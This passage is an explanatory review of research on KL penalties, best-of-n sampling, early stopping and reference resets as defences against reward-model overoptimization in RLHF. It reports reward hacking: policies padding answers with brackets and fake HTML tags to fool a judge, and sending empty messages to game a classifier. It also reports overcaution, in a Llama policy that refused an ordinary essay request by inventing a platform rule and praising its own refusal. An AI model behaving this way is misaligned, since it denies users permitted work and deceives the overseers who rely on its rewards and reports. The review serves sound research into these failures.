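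Their main runs had no KL penalty, which would make this worse because nothing in the objective discouraged the drift. But the missing penalty is unlikely to be the full explanation. Their few runs with a penalty reached the same gold reward at a given KL as the runs without one, and in the sentiment test by Amini and colleagues, PPO with a penalty also did worse than best-of-n.

The trained model may also be unable to represent the optimum. Amini and colleagues note that the formula for the penalized optimum assumes that some setting of the weights attains it. This assumption is demanding because a language model generates one token at a time. To sample from the penalized optimum, the model must multiply the reference probability of each next token by the average of exp(r/β) over everything that could follow, and then rescale. Its next-token probabilities must therefore include a forecast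 of the finished answer's score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive this form for their simplified models and find that the next-token probabilities depend on how much of the answer remains, even if the reference model's do not. Best-of-n needs no forecast because the reward model scores finished answers.

The gap may also arise because training falls short of the objective's optimum. Each update relies on a limited batch of sampled answers, and a run can end long before it converges. Gui and colleagues add a difficulty specific to the penalty. Training has to estimate the KL from samples, which is hard for long texts, and the optimizer can exploit errors in the estimate.

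These explanations can all be true at once, and the comparisons between RL and best-of-n do not separate them.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A more direct test is to use gradient training to make a model match the best-of-n distribution. That distribution is often close to the frontier, so a model that matched it well would show that a single set of weights can get that close. Three groups tried this in 2024.

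The obvious way to train a model to match best-of-n is supervised fine-tuning on answers that best-of-n has selected. The distribution that minimizes the training loss is exactly the best-of-n distribution, but Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model, and Amini and colleagues could not get a good trade-off between reward and KL. An objective can evidently have the right optimum and still produce a poor model, and the proof implies that the same thing happens when penalized RL falls below best-of-n.

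Gui and colleagues got much further by drawing n answers for each prompt and using the worst as well as the best. Compared with the reference model, best-of-n raises the log odds of the best answer over the worst by (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) on average, which is about 18 for n = 8. Their method, BoNBoN, trains the model towards that increase while also fine-tuning it on the best answers. On a dialogue task, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reached a win rate of around 85%, while best-of-8 itself would reach 88.9%.

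The margin alone was not enough, because a model can widen it by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and in these experiments it tended to go to very long ones. This is an example of training that moves probability in an unintended direction, although the method was not RL. Gui and colleagues' baselines also learned directly from preference pairs. At similar win rates, these baselines changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of its answers, but the comparison does not show how PPO would have done.

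Amini and colleagues' experiments bear more closely on RL, because they used PPO to minimize the KL divergence from the trained policy to best-of-n. They also derived a simpler objective that bounds this one:

(n−1) · average of log u − KL(π ‖ π₀).

Dividing this simpler objective by n−1 gives average reward minus a KL penalty, with log rank as the reward and β = 1/(n−1). Models trained on it performed about as well as models trained on the full objective. The imitating model that came closest to best-of-n in the sentiment test was therefore optimizing something very close to a KL-penalized objective. This makes it hard to attribute its advantage over ordinary PPO to the penalty itself wasting divergence. The choice of reward, or how PPO handles the reward's scale, seems a more likely cause.

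A second test by the same group was less decisive. They trained another 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100, and used a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Best-of-n scored highest throughout. The imitating model clearly beat ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, which make a model favour its more likely tokens. At 0.75 and 1, their win rates were comparable. A temperature of 1 is arguably the fairest setting for comparing objectives, because it samples from the trained distribution. The results show reward by temperature instead of reward by KL, so they provide little evidence about efficiency.

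Sessa and colleagues trained a T5 model to imitate best-of-8 when summarizing news articles, and found that results depended heavily on how training measured the policy's distance from that target. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the KL from best-of-n to the policy, and a policy-gradient method can minimize the KL in the opposite direction. Training on an equal mixture of the two objectives brought the policy close to best-of-8 by both measures, and its summaries ranked much higher than those from supervised fine-tuning alone.

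The method reaches larger n by repeating best-of-2. Best-of-2 applied to best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so ten rounds would give best-of-1,024. The model learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor, which is a lagging copy of itself. On Google's Gemma 7B, this method earned more reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than PPO, at each of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1.

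In one of their checks, two runs on Gemma 7B differed only in how the anchor followed the policy. One run reset the anchor to the current weights every 50 steps, and the other set it to a moving average of them. Reward rose at the same pace in both, but the KL was significantly lower with the moving average. Some of the KL in a training run can therefore come from the training procedure without increasing reward. It is uncertain whether this holds to the same degree for PPO with a fixed reference model.

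The 85% win rate suggests that limited expressiveness is not a severe obstacle at a modest KL, such as the 1.2 nats between best-of-8 and the reference model. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve extends to about 10 nats, where a model would have to reproduce a far more selective distribution. The Gemma comparison went further from the reference model, but it tested the method against REINFORCE rather than best-of-n, so it doesn't show how close gradient training can come to the frontier at that distance.

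## What happens when the penalty is strengthened, weakened or removed

A direct test of what a KL penalty contributes varies the penalty's weight and keeps everything else the same. Comparing RL with best-of-n cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because the two methods differ in many other ways. Gao and colleagues ran a direct test alongside their main experiment, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each.

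At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but made no measurable difference to the gold reward. This gain fits the proof about the penalized optimum, since an objective that penalizes divergence should reduce divergence that doesn't raise the proxy reward. But judged by the gold model's scores, the extra proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because it widened the gap between the two rewards.

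A penalized run settled at a smaller KL than an unpenalized run, with about the same gold reward that the unpenalized run had at that KL. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to early stopping, or ending a run before quality declines.

If the penalty works this way, its weight matters a lot. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL. If the proxy reward equals a·d and the penalty's weight is β, the penalized objective is a·d − β·d², which is highest at d = a/(2β). Halving β doubles this d and quadruples the KL. The table below uses a = 0.5 and the gold reward from the invented RL curve used earlier (α = 0.45, β = 0.15, where β is the curve's coefficient and not the penalty's weight).

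| Penalty weight | KL where the run settles (nats) | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 0.025 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 0.0125 | 400 | 0.01 |

In this example, weights of 0.05 and 0.025 both bring the gold reward close to its peak of 1.11, but halving the weight again to 0.0125 loses almost all of the gain. The best weight depends on where the gold reward peaks, so it cannot be found from the proxy reward alone. Choosing a good weight therefore requires the same knowledge as choosing when to stop optimizing.

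Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Every run also used PPO's built-in limit on each update. They observed that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why. An explicit penalty might help more with an algorithm that limits its updates less.

### A test with language models as judges

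A more recent sweep showed even less benefit from the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used language models, called judges, as reward models. Each judge reads an answer and scores it from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on scores from the gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first.

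Every policy trained with a direct judge showed severe reward hacking, meaning it exploited the judge's errors. Most of these policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as they did with larger proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Liu and colleagues then tried to prevent the fall with a KL penalty. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B against their largest direct judge, which had 14 billion parameters, with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

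They also write that policies earned high scores from the training judge when the penalty's weight was "larger than 0.01". A heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". The result for the gold judge doesn't depend on which word is right.

If the penalty acted purely as early stopping, a heavy enough weight should have halted the policy before quality fell. Perhaps even 0.1 was too light. Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The penalty's weight in judge points is therefore the nominal weight times that standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a nominal weight of 0.1 amounts to 0.2 points per nat. Once nearly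 all answers score close to 9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the same nominal weight amounts to only 0.01 points per nat. The penalty can thus weaken just as the policy learns to get consistently high scores from the judge.

This is only a possible explanation. The sweep compared scores and not KL divergences, so it is unclear how far each policy moved.

### Experiments in which the penalty helped

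The best recent evidence for the KL penalty comes from a paper that proposes a replacement for it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with no restraint, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization, the proposed replacement.

Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. The reasoning is that true quality should not differ sharply between very similar answers, so a narrow spike in the proxy reward is probably an error. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe a language model, so the support for the method is mainly experimental. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a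 region where the proxy is flat but wrong.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on two kinds of task. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward came from a reward model trained on preferences from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the final answers. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came either from fixed rules that checked the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that received both the model's answer and the correct one. The table gives win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and the share of problems solved for GSM8K.

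| Task and source of reward | Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
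| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Training with the KL penalty beat training without it in all five comparisons that used a learned reward or a judge, but in neither of the two that used fixed rules. The largest difference came from the 1.5B policy trained against the judge. It solved 55.5% of the GSM8K problems with the penalty and 1.9% without it, far fewer than before training. In the runs without a penalty, Ackermann and colleagues saw models fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. Because GSM8K has known answers, a faulty gold model cannot explain this collapse.

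The AlpacaFarm results are more informative about early stopping, because all of those runs used it, with or without a penalty. Training ended according to the win rate on the training prompts. The penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points, so in this setting it provided a benefit that early stopping did not, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found.

The AlpacaFarm comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues chose its weight from five candidates for the two smaller models and from two for the largest, whereas the unrestrained runs had no setting to tune. Results also varied a lot when the whole procedure was repeated with a new reference model and reward model. With the 1.5B policy, the penalized runs reached 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% in three repetitions. Gradient regularization did 1.6 to 3.2 points better than the penalty in each one.

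The two 2026 studies used different versions of GRPO, which could partly explain why they disagree. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their penalty kept its strength relative to the reward as scores became more alike. But the studies also differed in their tasks, judges and run lengths, and neither tested this explanation.

### Moving the reference model

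In a variant of the KL penalty called reference resets, the current policy periodically replaces the reference, and training continues with the penalty measured from the new one.

In theory, resetting the reference to the newly trained policy after each round should have the same effect as using a lighter penalty. The optimum after one round is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so after k rounds the factor is exp(k·r/β). Five rounds with a weight of 0.3 therefore have the same optimum as a single run with a weight of 0.06.

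Ackermann and colleagues tested this by resetting the reference model every 200 steps while training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. They used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The proxy reward behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed penalty weight that they tried matched the resets on a plot of gold reward against KL from the original model. Lowering the weight in steps during training helped, but less than resetting did.

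| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by the gold model, by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models. On AlpacaFarm, resets did little better than a fixed reference policy for the smallest model and slightly worse for the other two, so the advantage is not general.

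Where resets do help, the gold reward depends on more than how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty's weight did not alter the relationship between gold reward and KL. Changing the reference did alter it, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to the late part of each round. After the reward levelled off, the gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers, so the next round started from a region where the reward model was more reliable.

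The path of training therefore seems to matter as well as the total distance. Sessa and colleagues compared two anchors and found that one reached the same reward with less KL, which also suggests that the path matters.

### Penalties combined with several reward models

An older argument for the penalty is that it works best with better rewards. Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimized a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest score or the average minus a term that grows with the models' disagreement. In their PPO experiments, this reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without hurting performance. A small penalty was enough because combining the scores already limited the effect of some reward model errors.

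A newer benchmark raises doubts about the ensembles in this combination. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters without an explicit KL penalty, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold standard. Averaged over five runs, ordinary PPO reached a peak gold reward of 1.20 and GRPO reached 1.27. An ensemble that averaged its members' scores reached 0.94, and one that also subtracted their disagreement reached 1.00.

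Comparing methods at their peaks puts cautious ones at a disadvantage, because caution matters less when every run is stopped at its best point. An ensemble might still be better if training continued past the peak. The benchmark also leaves out the combination that Coste and colleagues recommended, so it doesn't contradict their result with a small penalty.

Wang and colleagues' own method reached the highest peak, 1.43. It adds a bonus to promising answers that the policy might produce too rarely. The bonus grew with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, on the assumption that the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away, but the method did not directly penalize that divergence.

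### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

DAPO was one of several large training recipes of 2025 that did not use a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list two others, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models. They likewise attribute the choice to the need to let the model move further from its starting point. They cite Moonshot AI's Kimi as an exception that kept the penalty to keep training stable.

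These recipes rely heavily on rewards that a program can check. A correct answer is correct however unusual the text around it, so there is much less reason to stay close to the reference model.

The penalty still hurt performance in this setting, lowering the 0.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K with fixed rules from 52.1% to 44.2%. Ackermann and colleagues carried over the penalty's weight of 0.05 from their other experiments without tuning it for this task, so a lighter penalty might have done less harm.

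The exact optimum of the penalized objective cannot explain such a large loss. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, so with a penalty weight of 0.05 the optimum would multiply its odds by up to exp(40) relative to a wrong answer with the same format. Even if the reference model solved a problem only once in a million attempts, always solving it would add about 14 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of about 0.7 points, which is much less than the reward. But a real model has to learn how to solve the problem, and its weights change in many other ways as it learns, which can also increase the penalty.

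Liu and colleagues found something similar when they trained the judges. They rewarded each judge based on how close its score came to the gold judge's, which a formula can check. A KL penalty didn't improve the judges, so the team left it out.

Rules can also miss part of what developers want. In the GSM8K runs, correctness was worth up to 2 points, but the formatting checks together were worth up to 3. Without regularization, the 0.5B model focused on formatting at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularization gave slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. The KL penalty gave the lowest accuracy of the three, so it did not fix this problem at the weight tested.

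### Stability, diversity and earlier abilities

A penalty that doesn't improve gold reward could still be worth having for its other purposes. There is much less evidence about these.

The effect of a penalty on stability was mixed in the repeated GSM8K runs with the 0.5B model. When a model acted as judge, the standard deviation of final accuracy across three runs was 3.8 percentage points without a penalty and 1.7 with one. With fixed rules, it was 0.3 points without a penalty and 1.2 with one. Three runs are too few to measure spread well, but these results are no reason to expect that a penalty always makes training more predictable.

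Unless its weight is large compared with typical differences in score, the KL penalty preserves diversity only among answers with nearly equal scores. At the penalized optimum, two answers with equal scores keep the relative odds they had before training. But at a weight of 0.05, a lead of 0.05 points multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 2.7, and a lead of one point multiplies them by exp(20), or about 485 million.

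The direction of the KL divergence weakens this protection further. It penalizes a policy heavily for adding text that the reference model rarely writes, but only lightly for dropping text that the reference model often writes. Suppose a policy drops a style that made up 10% of the reference model's answers and keeps everything else in proportion. The KL is −log 0.9, or about 0.11 nats, so the penalty is 0.005 points at a weight of 0.05. Dropping half of the reference model's answers would bring a penalty of 0.035 points. Even a slight bias in the reward model could outweigh either penalty.

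The clearest evidence that a penalty can preserve an earlier ability comes from the 1.5B policy trained against a judge on GSM8K. Before this training, the policy could solve more than a third of the problems. It lost nearly all of this ability when trained without the penalty, but improved when trained with it.

These penalty comparisons measured performance only on the task the model was training on. Developers also worry that a model trained on one task will become worse at others. The penalty doesn't directly protect other abilities, because training calculates KL only on the prompts it uses. A model trained on mathematics could become worse at translation without being penalized, unless the changes also affected its answers to the mathematics prompts. Staying close to the reference model on the training prompts may keep the weights from changing much overall, but how well that protects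 other abilities would need to be tested.

### What early stopping can replace

If the penalty only determined how far a policy moves, early stopping would be the simpler choice. Developers would not need to run a second model to calculate the divergence. They could also save several versions of the policy during one training run and choose among them afterwards, rather than repeat the training for each penalty weight.

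Developers need a signal for when to stop training early, however, and the proxy reward cannot provide one because it keeps rising during overoptimization. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a signal that requires no gold reward. They argue that KL penalties reduce reward hacking but restrict learning too much by constraining the probability of every token. In their reward model's internal representation, hacked answers tended to lie far from the reference model's answers. A statistical test flags these outliers, and developers can stop training when their share grows.

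This signal comes from the reward model's representation, so it could miss errors that don't show up there. A stronger external judge is not always a safeguard either, as Liu and colleagues found with their reasoning judges. The gold judge's scores for policies trained with these judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, so someone watching the scores would have had good reason to continue training.

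The researchers read a Llama policy's answers and found that it was refusing ordinary requests. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the model claimed that a platform policy forbade such writing, made up the policy's text, and then praised its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 examples they inspected were similar. The model also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

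The penalty sweep used a direct judge, so it is unclear whether a KL penalty would have prevented these refusals. If it had prevented them, the gold judge would have scored the improvement as a loss of quality. The GSM8K results don't have this weakness because they are based on the number of correct answers.

Early stopping also ends training on every prompt at once. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model without regularization on MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the categories fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000. On the easiest fifth it rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, so no single stopping point was best for both. The penalized optimum sets a separate distance from the reference model for each prompt, although a model with shared weights can only approximate this. The MATH experiment had no run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show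 whether one would have helped. With gradient regularization, accuracy was higher after 1,000 steps than after 250 in every difficulty group.

Neither early stopping nor a KL penalty corrects the reward model. Developers can correct it by pausing to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, training a new reward model and then continuing. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. Compared with a single round, splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the gold reward by β·d·log k, where β is the coefficient of the fitted curve, not the penalty's weight. With the invented coefficients used above, splitting a run to d = 7.4 into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.11 to 1.88. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. Gao and colleagues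 left both assumptions to future tests.

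## Whether KL from the reference model tracks overoptimization

A KL penalty and a fixed KL budget both rely on a policy's distance from the reference model to indicate how close it is to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues called KL an inadequate metric for comparing different optimization methods, but they found that it worked well within a single method.

### Within one method and setup

For a given optimization method, gold reward followed a smooth curve in KL, and the curve's coefficients changed steadily with the size of the proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict how high gold reward would peak for a proxy of a given size.

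KL also tracked overoptimization when Gao and colleagues changed the size of the policy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although a larger policy might be expected to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both. Results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. The number of training steps would have tracked overoptimization less well, because the larger policy had moved less far from the reference model after the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

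The KL at which the gold reward peaks depends on the reward model. Under the RL formula, a modest change in β moves the peak a long way. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 0.45, β = 0.15), the peak is at about 55 nats. Lowering β to 0.12, as a larger proxy might, moves it to about 245 nats, and raising β to 0.18 moves it to 20. A KL limit that suits one reward model could be far too loose or too tight for the next.

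Direct alignment methods, which have no separate reward model, produce similar curves. They train the policy directly on preference pairs, using the reward model's training loss with the reward replaced by β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant, which is what the reward equals when the policy is optimal under the KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. As KL rose, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint usually reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the training data, after which the win rate declined while KL kept rising.

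Policy size mattered much more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from its reference and began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest model overoptimized less, and hardly at all under one of the three methods. The two findings need not conflict, because in a direct method the policy also acts as the reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues found delays the decline.

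The same experiments give a reason to be careful with low KL values. The researchers measured how much of the log ratio between the trained model and the reference could be predicted from answer length. Length predicted more of it in smaller models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference. Because this measures length's share of the change rather than the size of the change, the low-KL models did not necessarily write longer answers. But the result suggests that under a tight KL limit, much of a policy's divergence may come from simple shortcuts.

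### Comparing different methods

Gao and colleagues point out that some changes raise KL without affecting either reward, while some very small changes alter behaviour a great deal. An example shows both effects. Suppose half of a reference model's answers use bullet points and half are plain prose, and neither reward depends on the layout. Independently of layout, 1% of answers contain an invented citation, which adds one point to the proxy reward and subtracts one point from the gold reward.

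| Policy | Bullet points | Invented citations | KL (nats) | Change in proxy reward | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New layout | 100% | 1% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Some invented citations | 50% | 10% | 0.14 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Many invented citations | 50% | 28% | 0.70 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| New layout and many invented citations | 100% | 28% | 1.40 | +0.27 | −0.27 |

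A policy that always uses bullet points has almost the same KL from the reference model as one that invents citations in 28% of its answers, although the first change is harmless and the second is a serious fault. A policy that invents citations ten times as often as the reference model has a much lower KL than the one that always uses bullet points. If RL adds harmless drift and best-of-n does not, the same KL reflects less exploitation under RL than under best-of-n, which would fit the gap that Gao and colleagues measured.

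Averaging over prompts can make a targeted change even harder to see. If a policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, and the reference model gives that answer once in 1,000 samples, the KL on that prompt is 6.9 nats. If such prompts make up 0.1% of the total, they raise the average KL by only 0.007 nats.

Comparisons within one method are safer, because the mix of harmless drift and exploitation probably stays similar from run to run. But changing the objective can make even these comparisons unreliable. In a study of direct alignment, adding a length correction to the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the relationship between KL and win rate. The corrected model did worse at low KL and still overoptimized.

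### How much divergence the preference data can support

The amount of divergence worth using also depends on how much the reward model could learn from its training data. Aouad and colleagues derived this relationship in a simplified model and then tested part of it.

Their model has a large set of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. The only information about the rewards comes from M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards. The reference policy picks an answer without knowing anything about rewards. The optimized policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL from the reference policy must not exceed K. Its average gain in gold reward then satisfies

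gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit on the gain from K and another from M, and the lower one applies. For K, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, by an inequality from information theory. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K), the square-root limit described earlier.

The proof bounds the gain from M comparisons by counting answers. The comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. They give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. Even with unlimited KL, a policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, which gives an expected gain of at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

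Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and M are large. They fully rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the relevant ranked answers at random and returns the best, much as best-of-n does. The result has the same form when the comparisons are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). The table gives the KL at which M becomes the limiting factor.

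| Comparisons | Largest useful KL if p = 0.1 (nats) | Largest useful KL if p = 0.01 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 38,400 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 300,000 | 11.0 | 8.7 |

Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful budget. The parameter p represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and there is no obvious way to measure it for a real dataset. The formula is therefore a better guide to how a budget should grow than to how large it should be.

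The theorem also doesn't show that a larger KL budget does harm. The proof that the limit is nearly attainable uses a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward then equals the average gold reward for every policy that relies on those comparisons, so extra KL doesn't help, but it does no harm either. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy has systematic errors, as trained reward models do.

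The experiments tested how the peak gold reward depends on M. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless comparisons, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak under best-of-n, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. These results rule out the faster forms of growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests did favour √(log M) over log M when the comparisons were noiseless. With simulated disagreement, which changed about a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained roughly 95% of the variation.

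This is good evidence that preference data limit the achievable reward, but the fits support the rule for setting KL only indirectly, because they describe the height of the peak and not the KL at which it occurs. Best-of-n also stopped at n = 8,192, about 8 nats, so a proxy trained on many comparisons might have peaked later. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so we can't tell whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much. Their assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less of a problem, because the predicted curve fitted well even though the gold scores were skewed on all four prompts they examined.

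Gao and colleagues also found that four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher one.

A KL threshold that is safe in one setup may therefore not be safe in another. Hilton and Gao's figure of about 10 nats for summarization depended on their method, their reward model and the comparisons behind it. Another team would have to repeat the measurement before using that figure as a limit.

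### When the reference model is not trustworthy

A small KL is reassuring only if the reference model behaves well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that when both the reference policy and the proxy reward are poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to bad behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

Reference models learn largely by imitating people, but a policy can be close to the reference model without being close to those people, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

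Suppose that people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitating model takes it 1% of the time because its training data didn't rule it out. The KL from the people to the model, which imitation training minimizes, is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do. Optimization can then make the action much more common with only a small KL penalty, as with the invented citations.

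Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its training data, with more weight on those that take fewer bits to write down. One such explanation is that the people being imitated will behave normally until some new kind of event occurs, and will then maximize reward. This explanation makes the same predictions as ordinary imitation until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before the event counts against it.

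If the explanation takes 20 extra bits to write down, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of ordinary imitation. A policy that starts maximizing reward after the event has a KL from the imitator of at most 20·log 2, or about 14 nats, over its lifetime. More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

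Real language models only roughly resemble this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The original Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the reference model. They designed the policy to keep its KL from the reference model within 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

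With 20 nats of KL, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, earning the policy half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the policy's first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral also predicted more empty messages, so the policy could keep sending them with almost no additional KL. With 10 nats, the policy did the same thing less consistently.

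A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps sending empty replies. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats away from the human text that Mixtral had learned to imitate.

GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. It also preferred the 10-nat policy to the 20-nat policy 82% of the time. KL therefore ranked the two trained policies correctly, but even the 10-nat budget was too large. The reward in this experiment was crude, so a larger budget might work with a good preference model.

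The experiment also shows why KL per token can be misleading. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL instead.

They do not recommend replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure of how much two distributions differ. Under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference model is perfect. A limit on KL at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible.

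Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference model, which would consider several plausible models of the people and give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one plausible model gives a harmful action a 2% probability and another gives it zero, the pessimistic model gives it zero, and no policy with a finite KL from it can take that action. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the system would ask a person for help in the remaining cases. With high probability, a policy's KL from the pessimistic model is at least as large as its KL from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such a model.

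### Distance hidden by a new reference model

Each time the reference is reset to the current policy, the measured KL returns to zero. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty weight is 1. If each round reaches its optimum, it raises the average score by 1 and ends 0.5 nats from its own reference. After five rounds, the average score has risen by 5 and the policy is 12.5 nats from the original model. The KL measured in the latest round is only 0.5 nats, and the sum over all five rounds is only 2.5.

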